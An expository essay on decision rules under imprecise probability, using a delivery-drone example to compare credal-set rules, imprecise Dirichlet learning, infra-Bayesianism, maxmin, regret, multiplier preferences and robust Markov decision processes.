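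Computing a lower expectation often requires checking only the corners of the set. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a small programming language for this. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The lowest and highest values for each move give four combinations to check, and the robot's chance of reaching the goal is between 0.36 and 0.81. The number of combinations doubles with each additional unknown probability, so the language also has approximate methods for larger problems.

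Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, justifies requiring convexity by pointing out that adding weighted averages to a set never changes an action's worst case, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. The added averages do matter for other purposes. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the events are independent. The equal average of their views gives each event a probability of 1/2 and gives both happening together a probability of 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. A convex set that contains both experts' views therefore also contains distributions in which the events are correlated, which neither expert believes.

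### Choosing without a ranking

The set of probabilities alone does not rank flying against waiting. Several decision rules do not require such a ranking. They remove the actions that an agent has reason to reject and leave the rest.

- *E-admissibility*, which Levi defended, keeps an action if it has the highest expected value under at least one member of the set.
- *Maximality*, which Walley preferred, removes an action only if some single alternative is better under every member.
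- *Interval dominance* removes an action only if some alternative's lower expectation is above that action's upper expectation.

All three rules allow the drone either to fly or to wait, because the set includes crash probabilities above and below the 1/11 threshold. The rules differ in what they allow once the drone has more options. Suppose it has two more. It can fly with a light load, earning 4 points if it arrives and losing 50 if it crashes, for an expected value of 4 − 54*p*. It can also fly with the full load and give up one point for a landing permit it doesn't need.

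| Action | Value if *p* = 2% | Value if *p* = 15% | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly with full load | 7.8 | −6.5 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Fly with light load | 2.9 | −4.1 | removes | keeps | keeps |
| Fly with full load and buy permit | 6.8 | −7.5 | removes | removes | keeps |

The light load is never the best choice, because a full load is better if the crash probability is below 10.7% and waiting is better if it is above 7.4%. Maximality still keeps the light load, because neither alternative is better at every value. Buying the permit is a point worse than not buying it, whatever the crash probability. Interval dominance keeps even this option, because it compares only the two options' ranges, which overlap. An agent that used only interval dominance could therefore buy the permit and lose a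 point with no benefit.

In general, every E-admissible action is also maximal once clearly inferior actions are removed, and every maximal action survives interval dominance. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) uses the first relation to reduce computation. A program can find the maximal actions, then check whether each one beats all the others under some distribution.

The choice between E-admissibility and maximality is harder. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The options include a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a sure payment of 2.35. The first bet is worth more than the sure payment if the chance of heads is below about 41%, and the second is worth more if the chance is above 35%. The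 sure payment is therefore never the best option, so E-admissibility removes it, but maximality keeps it. The maxmin rule requires it, because its lowest expected value is higher than that of any other option. E-admissibility, which is Levi's rule, thus forbids the choice that a cautious agent might find most natural. Levi's supporters can answer that the agent would be choosing an option that is not the best under any probability it considers possible.

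Under any of the three rules, shrinking the credal set never permits more actions. If the upper crash probability fell from 15% to 9%, for example, flying would be worth at least 0.1 points, and all three rules would exclude waiting. At 15%, they permit both actions and give the drone no way to choose between them. Williamson regards this as paralysis, while the encyclopedia treats it as an accurate picture of a decision that the evidence does not settle. A program still has to do one or the other, so its designer can add a second rule, such as waiting unless flying is the only permitted action. That second rule then determines what the drone does whenever the first permits both actions.

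If a single probability is too precise for the evidence, a range that ends at exactly 15% may be too. The encyclopedia answers that any representation of belief simplifies, and an agent should add only as much complexity as its purpose requires. That is reasonable in general, but the endpoints can decide the drone's action. The drone must fly if the upper limit is 9.0% but may wait if it is 9.2%. It is also hard to test whether the limits are right. Some scoring rules for single probabilities give honest reports the best expected score. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no rule that produces a single-number score can do this in the same strict sense for imprecise forecasts.

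### Learning, and starting from ignorance

An agent with a credal set normally learns by updating each member separately with Bayes's rule, after dropping any member that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Suppose the drone knows that the crash probability on its route is either 2% or 15%, and gives the 15% model a weight of between 20% and 60%. The overall crash probability then lies between 4.6% and 9.8%, so the drone may fly or wait. If another drone then crashes on a comparable flight, the weight on the 15% model rises to between 65% and 92%, because a crash is 7.5 times as likely under that model. The overall crash probability rises to between 10.5% and 13.9%. Waiting is now better under every member of the set, although the crash probability still differs from one member to another.

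This works only because the drone did not start from total ignorance. Let *w* be a member's initial weight on the 15% model. After one crash, its new weight is

0.15*w* / (0.15*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*)).

As *w* runs from 0 to 1, so does the result. A drone that begins with every possible weight therefore still has every possible weight after the crash. More evidence doesn't narrow the range, a phenomenon philosophers call *belief inertia*. The records with 15 crashes in 100 flights favour the 15% model over the 2% model by about 75 million to one. But a member of the set that initially gave the 15% model one chance in 75 million ends at about one half, and members that began lower can end anywhere between zero and one half.

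Walley regarded this as a harmless consequence of an extreme starting point, and Susanna Rinard concludes that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to discard any probabilities in the set that made the evidence very unlikely. That would let the drone learn, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

There is a good argument that an agent with no information should give every uncertain event the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1, a state of total ignorance. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) describes two principles behind the argument. The *symmetry principle* requires an ignorant agent not to favour any outcome over another. The *embedding principle* requires that the probability of an event not depend on how the agent divides up the other possibilities.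 A uniform distribution breaks the embedding principle, since it gives a crash a probability of 1/2 if the only alternative is "arrives" but 1/3 if the alternatives are "arrives on time" and "arrives late". Walley proved that total ignorance is the only coherent model that satisfies both principles.

Walley's solution was the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which allows every probability between 0 and 1 for the next outcome before any data arrive but can still learn. Each of its priors is equivalent to having already seen *s* imaginary flights, of which a fraction *t* crashed. The model fixes *s* and includes every *t* between 0 and 1. Updating a prior on *n* crashes in *N* real flights gives a probability of (*n* + *st*)/(*N* + *s*) that the next flight will crash, so the limits across all the priors are *n*/(*N* + *s*) and (*n* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*).

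| Evidence | Crash probability with *s* = 1 | Crash probability with *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 10 flights, no crashes | 0 to 9.1% | 0 to 16.7% |
| 21 flights, no crashes | 0 to 4.5% | 0 to 8.7% |
| 100 flights, 15 crashes | 14.9% to 15.8% | 14.7% to 16.7% |

*Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley suggested a value of *s* between 1 and 2. With two outcomes, this range covers some familiar single priors, such as the uniform prior (*s* = 2 and *t* = 1/2). The choice within this range still matters. With *s* = 1, flying becomes the only permitted action after 11 flights without a crash, and with *s* = 2, after 21. The drone can't learn the right value of *s* from the flights, because *s* determines how fast it learns from them.

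Even with *s* = 2, the model may learn too quickly. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with single events that disable several components at once, concludes that it does so when a type of failure has not yet occurred. Its alternative limits *t* to a plausible range and allows a range of values for *s*. This is also useful because the range of estimates can widen when the data conflict with the prior. Suppose the drone's designers expect a crash rate of 2% to 6% and let *s* vary from 10 to 100. If 4 of 100 flights crash, as they expected, the range narrows to between 3% and 5%. If 15 crash, it becomes 8.5% to 14.2%, which is wider than before the flights. The single distribution over the drone's two weather models became more certain when updated on the same records. Like the spread-out catch-all, the wider model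 could still miss a cluster of crashes.

Piatti and colleagues found a more serious problem. Suppose the crash log has a small chance of recording a safe flight as a crash, or a crash as a safe flight. Walley's set includes priors that make it almost certain that the drone never crashes. A single recorded crash would rule that out if the log were perfect, but when the log can contain errors, the most extreme of these priors imply that all 15 recorded crashes are probably mistakes. However many flights the log records, some priors will be so extreme that the data barely change their predictions. The same is true of priors that make a crash almost certain, so the range stays at 0 to 100%. Removing the extreme priors would let the drone learn again, but the set would no longer satisfy both principles of ignorance. Since almost every real observation can be wrong, Piatti and colleagues doubt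 that anyone can use such a weak starting point in practice. To learn from a credal set, an agent therefore needs to start with some substantive assumption.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, began publishing *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning agents with such beliefs. Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the failure of realizability. The world contains the agent itself and may contain other systems more complex than the agent, so the agent can't compute a complete and correct model of it. The agent may still be able to learn that the world has some simple property. For example, a sequence of digits might have a 0 in every second place and follow no discernible pattern elsewhere. The hypothesis "every second digit is 0" is represented by the set of all probability distributions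 that satisfy it, whatever they predict for the other digits.

Kosoy's thesis applies the idea to traffic lights. In an imaginary town, one road leads to the beach and another to the cinema. The residents make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but nobody can predict how they will divide those trips between the two, and the division may depend on how the lights are set. Each hypothesis fixes the average total, and its credal set contains every possible division. The traffic-light controller can learn the total and prepare for the worst division without modelling why people choose one destination over the other.

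An infra-Bayesian agent chooses plans by the maxmin rule. Explanations of the theory often describe an opponent named Murphy, who picks the worst distribution in the set. Kosoy notes that Murphy need not exist and is only a mathematical way to represent caution about uncertainty that has no probabilities.

The theory also keeps ordinary uncertainty, and combines hypotheses differently depending on which kind of uncertainty applies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version simple enough to run on a computer. If the drone has good reason to give equal weight to crash probabilities of 2% and 15%, it forms a *weighted mixture*, in which flying is worth the average of 7.8 and −6.5, or 0.65, so it flies. If it has no basis for any weights, it forms an *unweighted mixture*, which puts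 both models in one set and gives flying the worst value, −6.5, so it waits. The drone can also form a weighted mixture of sets. If it gives equal weight to one set running from 2% to 6% and another from 10% to 15%, it takes the worst value in each, 3.4 and −6.5, and averages them to get −1.55.

Infra-Bayesianism departs most from earlier work on credal sets in how it updates. Diffractor uses a game to illustrate the difficulty. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It knows that one of two sets of rules applies, but has no probabilities for them. Under COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and after tails it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

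The agent should say "tails" after tails, since that helps under COPY and does no harm under REVERSE HEADS. Before the toss, a plan to say "tails" after heads as well is worth 0.5 on average under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. A plan to say "heads" after heads is worth 1 under COPY but only 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25. The agent should plan to say "tails" after heads too, because that plan has the higher guarantee.

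If the coin comes up heads and the agent updates each set of rules separately in the usual way, either answer earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. This happens because the update leaves out the value of the tails branch, which differed between the two sets of rules.

Infra-Bayesianism keeps that value by storing each possibility as a pair. One part is a *scaled measure*, a probability distribution multiplied by a number λ, and the other is an *offset* *b*, a fixed amount of value. The pair assigns a plan the value

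λ × (expected reward) + *b*.

Before the toss, both sets of rules have λ = 1 and *b* = 0. When the coin comes up heads, the update has three steps.

1. For each pair, remove the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. Only the heads branch remains, and the scale falls from 1 to 1/2, the probability of heads.
2. Add to the offset whatever the agent would have earned on average in the removed branch, multiplied by that branch's probability. This is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under COPY, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS.
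3. Rescale all the pairs together so that a reward of 0 in every case has a lower expectation of 0, and a reward of 1 in every case has a lower expectation of 1.

Before the rescaling, the values are as follows.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

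The lower expectations match those of the original plans, so the agent sticks to its plan and says "tails". Rescaling turns 0.25 and 0.5 into 0 and 0.5, which leaves the order unchanged.

A Bayesian agent has only one pair, so the offset would add the same amount to every answer and could not affect the choice. Aryal and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when it has a single pair. The offset matters only when there are several pairs with different offsets, because it can change which pair is the worst case.

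The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice depends on what it would have done in a situation that did not arise. If it had foolishly planned to say "heads" after tails, the offset for COPY would be 0 instead of 0.5, and the lower expectations after heads would be 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails". The agent would then do better to say "heads", although it has seen the same result and faces the same two sets of rules. Someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities should matter will find this odd. Kosoy and Appel accept it because they want the agent to act as it would have chosen to before the toss.

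The full theory is more general than pairs of this kind. It allows negative measures in intermediate steps, and it can represent an environment that reacts to the agent's whole plan, such as a market that anticipates a trading program. Diffractor represents such environments using what he calls the "Nirvana trick". The agent's set contains one environment for each plan that others might expect it to follow, and each environment gives the agent an enormous reward if it departs from that plan. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he always picks the environment for the plan the agent actually follows. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the theory's developers now recommend as a first introduction, mostly avoids these complications by working only with credal sets.

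Infra-Bayesianism does not require the agent to have an exact model of the world, but it still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which the world must belong to at least one of the agent's sets. In Kosoy's town, residents can switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema without violating this requirement. But if they make more leisure trips in summer than in winter, the average total is not constant, and the true pattern of traffic lies outside every set the controller considers.

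## The view that caution belongs in the decision rule

With more hypotheses, Kosoy's traffic controller could allow for busier summers, but its hypotheses would still leave out other patterns. Wald, and later some economists and control engineers, kept the agent's models and instead changed its decision rule to look for an action that does tolerably well even if the models are wrong. Some such rules protect an agent that may be trusting the wrong model on its list, and others also protect it when every model on the list is wrong.

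### Maxmin expected utility

The maxmin rule, which picks the action with the best worst case, values an action *f* at

min over *p* in *C* of E_p[*u*(*f*)],

where *C* is a set of probability distributions, *u*(*f*) is the utility of the action's outcome and E_p is the average under the distribution *p*. The drone flies if its range of crash probabilities is 2% to 6% (3.4 points at worst) and waits if the range extends to 15% (−6.5 at worst). Only the top of the range matters here. The drone makes the same choice whether its designers think 15% barely possible or the likeliest figure of all.

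*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave the rule a foundation like the one Savage gave to expected utility. The paper starts from a version of Ellsberg's puzzle with two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportion. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A. As with the urn of 90 marbles, someone who considers a set of priors and ranks bets by their lowest expected utility would choose this way.

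Their theorem replaces the usual *independence axiom*, under which an agent that prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a lottery between *f* and any third act to the same lottery between *g* and that act. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone bets on black or on red from urn B. The chance of winning is then 50% whatever the urn contains, so the coin removes the ambiguity. An agent that dislikes ambiguity should value this hedge more than either bet alone, but independence rules this out. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third act has a sure outcome, which can't hedge anything. They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either. An agent that satisfies these and some more routine axioms chooses exactly as the maxmin rule would for some closed, convex set *C*. Only one such set fits its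 choices, unless it is indifferent between everything. The axioms were designed to permit hedges like the coin that makes Soares's tennis bet acceptable, even though that coin looked like an awkward patch.

The theorem doesn't settle what *C* means. *C* may be the set of distributions the agent believes possible, or a smaller set plus a margin added by a cautious designer. A drone that waits could have a *C* of 2% to 15% for either reason, and nobody could tell which from its choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that nothing in the theorem ties *C* to the information the agent has.

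We can at least check whether a maxmin choice is reasonable, because under fairly general conditions it is also the choice of a Bayesian with the least favourable prior. Jack Good proposed in 1952 that a maxmin solution is reasonable if and only if that prior is, and Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, want to keep this test. Waiting is the best choice for a Bayesian who puts the crash probability above 9.1%. If the drone's operators could not seriously believe a probability that high, they should shrink the set before they trust the rule.

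### Regret

Savage's own book also contains a rule that needs no prior. The *regret* of an action under a model is the expected value of the best available action under that model minus the expected value of the action taken. *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest regret over the models is smallest. The drone's regrets over the range from 2% to 15% are as follows.

| Action | Regret if *p* = 2% | Regret if *p* = 15% | Largest regret |
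|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Wait | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |

Under minimax regret the drone flies, while under the maxmin rule it would have stayed on the ground, because minimax regret counts a missed delivery in good weather as a loss and the maxmin rule does not. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the upper limit exceeds 16.2%. These figures assume that the drone must either fly or wait. If it can randomise, its best choice is to fly with probability 6/11, which limits its largest regret to about 3.5 points.

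Minimax regret favours compromises, even poor ones. If the drone can also fly with a light load, worth 4 − 54*p*, the rule selects that option because its largest regret is only 4.9. Yet the light load is not the best option at any crash probability, and a coin toss between waiting and flying with a full load would be worth more than the light load at every *p*, at 5 − 55*p*.

A more serious objection to minimizing the largest regret is that the ranking of two actions can depend on a third that the agent doesn't take. Suppose that a drone that stays grounded can buy a ticket that costs 2 points and pays 40 if another drone crashes on the route. The ticket is worth −1.2 points at a crash probability of 2% and 4 points at 15%. Flying now has a regret of 10.5 at 15%, because the ticket does well there. The ticket's largest regret is 9, at 2%, and the largest regret for waiting is still 7.8.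 The drone therefore switches from flying to waiting because a ticket that it doesn't buy has become available. The maxmin rule values each action independently of the others, so an added option never changes how it ranks the existing ones. One can defend the switch by saying that regret is about missed opportunities and the ticket is a new one to miss. That plausibly describes how a person might feel, but it's a poor reason for the drone to stay grounded.

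*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) modifies the rule so that the agent can learn. It gives each distribution a weight and multiplies the distribution's regrets by that weight. Suppose the drone considers two crash probabilities, 2% and 15%, and starts with a weight of 1 on each. It then learns that a comparable flight crashed, and resets the weights in proportion to the probability each model gave a crash, keeping the largest at 1. The 15% model keeps its weight of 1, and the weight of the 2% model falls to 0.02/0.15, or about 0.13. Waiting now has a weighted regret of 1.0, against 6.5 for flying, so the drone waits. The weighting avoids the belief inertia of a set that contains every prior.

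### Smooth ambiguity and satisficing

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a compromise between averaging over models and fearing the worst one. Their *smooth ambiguity* model gives each model *q* a prior weight μ(*q*), calculates the action's expected utility under each model, and passes that number through a function φ before averaging:

φ⁻¹( Σ μ(*q*) φ(E_q[*u*(*f*)]) ).

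If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary Bayesian averaging. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as values rise, models that predict low values count for more than their weight. A common choice is φ(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/ξ), where a smaller ξ means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. If the drone gives equal weight to the 2% and 15% models, under which flying is worth 7.8 and −6.5 respectively, the plain average is 0.65. With ξ = 100, the drone values flying at 0.4 and flies. With ξ = 10, it values flying at −1.7 and waits.

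Hansen and Sargent derive the exponential version by assuming that the agent distrusts its prior and considers every alternative, with a penalty that grows with the alternative's distance from the original. The least favourable prior, after the penalty, gives more weight to the models under which the action does badly. For the drone with ξ = 10, it puts 81% on the 15% model instead of 50%, and the action's value with the penalty included is the same −1.7. An agent that dislikes ambiguity in this way therefore behaves like one that worries about having the wrong prior.

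Policy analysts often prefer a looser standard. To *satisfice* is to accept an option that is good enough rather than seek the best, and *robust satisficing* means choosing the option that stays good enough over the widest range of conditions. In Robust Decision Making, which grew out of Lempert, Popper and Bankes's work at RAND, analysts simulate a plan under many plausible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They have to agree on what counts as failure, but not on how likely each future is. If the drone's operator needs an average of at least 3 points a trip to stay in business, waiting always fails, while flying succeeds up to a crash probability of 6.4%. If the operator only needs to avoid an average loss of more than 2 points, waiting always succeeds, while flying succeeds only up to 10.9%. The threshold takes the place of the prior or worst case used in the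 other rules, and it can be easier to justify because a budget often sets it.

### When the models agree and may still be wrong

Flying beats waiting under both of the drone's original weather models, so a drone using the maxmin rule, minimax regret or the smooth model will fly, however strongly it dislikes ambiguity. None of the three allows for the possibility that both weather models are wrong. In 2001, Hansen and Sargent adapted a method from control engineering that does. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes an agent using this method as having a best guess *q* that it does not fully trust.

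The agent considers every distribution *p*, including ones that nobody has proposed as a model, but makes a distribution count for less the further it lies from *q*. The *multiplier rule* values an action at

min over *p* of { E_p[*u*(*f*)] + λ*R*(*p*‖*q*) }.

*R*(*p*‖*q*) is the *relative entropy*, the average under *p* of log(*p*/*q*). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. λ measures how much the agent trusts its model. As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility under *q*. One can picture an opponent who picks *p* to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty for moving away from *q*, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

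Searching over every distribution sounds hopeless, but the minimum has a closed form:

−λ log E_q[exp(−*u*/λ)].

The agent needs only its own model to calculate it. Take λ = 50 and the 2% model.

1. The utility of arriving is 10, and exp(−10/50) is about 0.819. The utility of crashing is −100, and exp(100/50) is about 7.389.
2. The average under the model is 0.98 × 0.819 + 0.02 × 7.389, or about 0.950.
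3. Multiplying the logarithm of 0.950 by −50 gives about 2.6 points.

The two exponentials also show which distribution the agent guards against. That distribution shifts weight from arriving to crashing, raising the odds of a crash about ninefold. The table splits the value of flying into its value under that distribution and the penalty for the distribution's distance from the model.

| Crash probability in the model | Least favourable crash probability | Value of flying there | Penalty | Total |
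|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.6% | −7.1 | 9.7 | 2.6 |
| 6% | 36.6% | −30.2 | 20.6 | −9.7 |

(The second total differs slightly from the sum because of rounding.) Waiting is worth 0 under every distribution. At λ = 50 the drone flies only if the crash probability in its model is below 2.8%, instead of the usual 9.1%, so a drone with only the 2% model would fly and one with only the 6% model would wait.

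The drone's decision therefore depends heavily on λ. With the 6% model, it waits if λ is below about 130 and flies if λ is higher. A value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff requires doubling λ to keep the choices the same. Strzalecki shows how to measure a person's λ from how much they would pay to bet on an urn with known contents instead of an unknown one, but an artificial agent has no such preference to measure until someone specifies it.

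Economists have also used *detection error probabilities*, which Strzalecki credits to Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent. A detection error probability is how often a statistician with the available data would confuse the model with the distribution the agent is guarding against. After five flights, someone deciding whether the crash probability was 6% or 36.6% would be wrong about 18% of the time, so it is sensible to guard against the higher figure. After 100 flights on the same route, mistakes would be extremely rare, and λ = 50 would be hard to defend. But flights in calmer places are weak evidence about the drone's route today, so someone has to judge how many of them to count.

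A Bayesian can object that this is just a stronger dislike of crashes. Averaging exp(−*u*/λ) over *q* is the same as taking an expected utility with different utilities. At λ = 50, the drone makes the same choices as a Bayesian that counts a crash as a loss of 352 points instead of 100. Strzalecki accepts that choices like these alone cannot distinguish the two agents. They differ once some of the odds are known. On a route with a well-established crash rate of 6%, a multiplier agent would apply no penalty and fly, while the Bayesian with the inflated loss would still wait. For the same reason, a multiplier agent prefers the urn with 50 balls of each colour to the unknown one.

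The multiplier rule is also closer to Savage's theory than the maxmin rule is. Both belong to a broad family called *variational preferences*, in which the agent adds a penalty to the expected utility under each distribution and then takes the lowest total. The maxmin rule makes the penalty zero inside the set *C* and infinite outside it. Strzalecki proved that, if there are enough distinct events, the multiplier rule is the only rule in this family that satisfies the sure-thing principle, with expected utility as its limiting case. Whether a multiplier agent can make Ellsberg's choices from the urn of 90 marbles therefore depends on how it describes the problem. Those choices break the principle if the agent takes the three colours as its states, but it can make them if it treats each of the 61 possible mixtures as a state and the draw as a lottery with known odds.

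### Structured models and their protective belt

The multiplier rule starts from one model, but the drone has two. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend it to a list. They call the models that someone has a reason to propose *structured models* and write *Q* for the list. All other distributions are *unstructured*. Nobody believes in the unstructured ones in particular, and they serve only to show how an action might fare if the structured models were off. The agent values an action at

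min over *p* of { E_p[*u*(*f*)] + λ × (smallest *R*(*p*‖*q*) over *q* in *Q*) }.

Each distribution now carries a penalty for its distance from the nearest structured model. The unstructured distributions form what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a "protective belt" around the list, and those further out matter less. The calculation is no harder than before, because the agent can work out the closed form for each structured model and take the smallest result. For the drone, the results are 2.6 and −9.7. It takes −9.7 and therefore waits, even though flying is better under both of its models and the probabilities in its list haven't changed.

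An agent that fears misspecification may wait even when acting is better under every one of its structured models. In this framework, an agent is *misspecification neutral* if it takes the better action in all such cases. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a neutral agent must be a maxmin agent, with the structured models as its set. On their account, the maxmin rule expresses aversion to ambiguity and complete trust that one of the listed models, or some mixture of them, is right. An agent that uses the rule to protect against a bad list has the wrong rule, unless its designers have already included the likely errors in the list.

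The framework separates the two attitudes by describing the agent with two rankings, following *Objective and Subjective Rationality*. The first contains only the comparisons that every model on the list supports, so it may leave some pairs of actions unranked. The second must rank every pair, because the agent has to act. Fear of misspecification affects the first ranking, where the agent judges an action under each model with a penalty for that model's possible errors. Aversion to ambiguity affects how the agent ranks the remaining pairs in the second. With λ = 50, flying beats waiting under the drone's 2% model and loses under its 6% model, so the first ranking leaves the two unranked. Under an axiom that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call *caution*, the agent then takes the sure option unless every model favours the uncertain one.

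An agent can drop caution but keep its fear of misspecification by giving the models prior weights and averaging their penalised values instead of taking the lowest. With equal weights on the drone's two models, the four combinations are as follows.

| How the drone treats its two models | Trusts each model | Doubts each model (λ = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages them | 5.6 (fly) | −3.5 (wait) |
| Takes the worse one | 3.4 (fly) | −9.7 (wait) |

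Moving down a column adds aversion to ambiguity, and moving to the right adds fear of misspecification. In this example, only fear of misspecification changes the decision. A drone that averages over its models will fly if it gives the 6% model a probability of less than about 21%. An agent with just one model faces no ambiguity but can still fear that the model is wrong.

An agent that thinks all its models are false can't sensibly give each one a probability of being true, so its prior weights need a new meaning. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the weight on a model as the probability that it is the best approximation on the list. This makes it less odd that the drone became almost certain of the 6% model after seeing 15 crashes in 100 flights. If the real figure is 15%, the 6% model is the closer of the two, and the drone can reasonably be certain of that. Its mistake was to act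 as though the closest model were right. After the same 100 flights, a drone that averages with λ = 50 would value flying at about −9.7 and wait, whereas the ordinary Bayesian drone expects to gain 3.4 from flying.

With a fixed λ, the drone would also wait after 6 crashes in 100 flights, even though that record fits its favoured model perfectly. Giacomo Lanzani has since proposed that an agent adjust its caution to how well its models fit the data.

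The same λ can produce much less caution under a different distance measure. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider the *Gini index*, which measures distance by squared differences. For payoffs like the drone's, the value under each model is then the expected payoff, minus the variance divided by 2λ. The drone still waits at λ = 50, but it values flying at −3.4 instead of −9.7 under the 6% model, because the least favourable crash probability is 18.4% instead of 36.6%. Both measures put an infinite penalty on outcomes that a model rules out, so the belt protects the agent against wrong probabilities but not against something missing from every model.

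### Agents that act many times

A real drone makes a series of decisions, and each one affects where it is when it makes the next. The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a table *P* that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out how to solve one. Let *v*(*s*) be the most that the agent can expect to earn from state *s*. Then

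*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*v*(*s′*)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. This is the *Bellman equation*. A program can start with any guess for *v*, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls to a tenth of its size within 22 passes.

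In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the table *P* belongs to an *uncertainty set*. It looks for the policy, or plan for choosing actions, whose expected total reward is highest under the worst table in the set for that policy. This is the maxmin rule applied to whole policies. Finding such a policy is difficult because a table may have thousands of rows, and the worst table for a policy depends on all of them together.

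Most work on the subject avoids this with an assumption called *rectangularity*. In the simplest version, each pair of state and action has its own set of possible rows, *U*(*s*, *a*), and the uncertainty set contains every table that takes one row from each. What the environment does in one place then places no limits on what it may do in another. The worst row for each pair can be found separately, which gives the robust Bellman equation:

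*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *P*(*s*, *a*) in *U*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*v*(*s′*)].

The program solves the problem by the same repeated passes, but adds a small search for the worst row at each step. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes (2025)* explains that the error still shrinks on every pass.

Suppose the drone's trip has two legs with a relay station between them, where it may stop safely for 0 points. Each leg has a crash probability of 1% or 8%, depending on whether there is a storm, and discounting doesn't matter over so short a trip. Working backwards:

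- at the relay, going on is worth at least 10 − 110 × 0.08 = 1.2 points, so the drone would go on;
- at the start, flying is worth at least 0.92 × 1.2 − 0.08 × 100 = −6.9 points, so the drone waits.

Suppose the forecasters are sure that there is only one storm, though they can't say which leg it is on. The drone's chance of completing both legs is 0.92 × 0.99, or about 91.1%, wherever the storm is. Flying the whole trip is worth about 0.2 points, so the drone should go. The robust Bellman equation can't use this information. It puts a storm on the second leg to compute the relay's value, then puts another on the first leg to compute the start's value. Grand-Clément covers uncertainty sets that limit how many such bad cases can occur together, under the name "lightning does not strike twice".

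On a two-leg route, the drone could check both positions of the storm. But if a route has 20 legs and the weather on each may depend on the weather on the others, there are more than a million combinations, whereas treating each leg separately takes only 40 checks per pass. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes (2024)* reports that, for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. The best policy may also have to depend on the whole history, not just the current state. Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is the minimal assumption for a Bellman equation to work, so the computational convenience comes with the extra pessimism.

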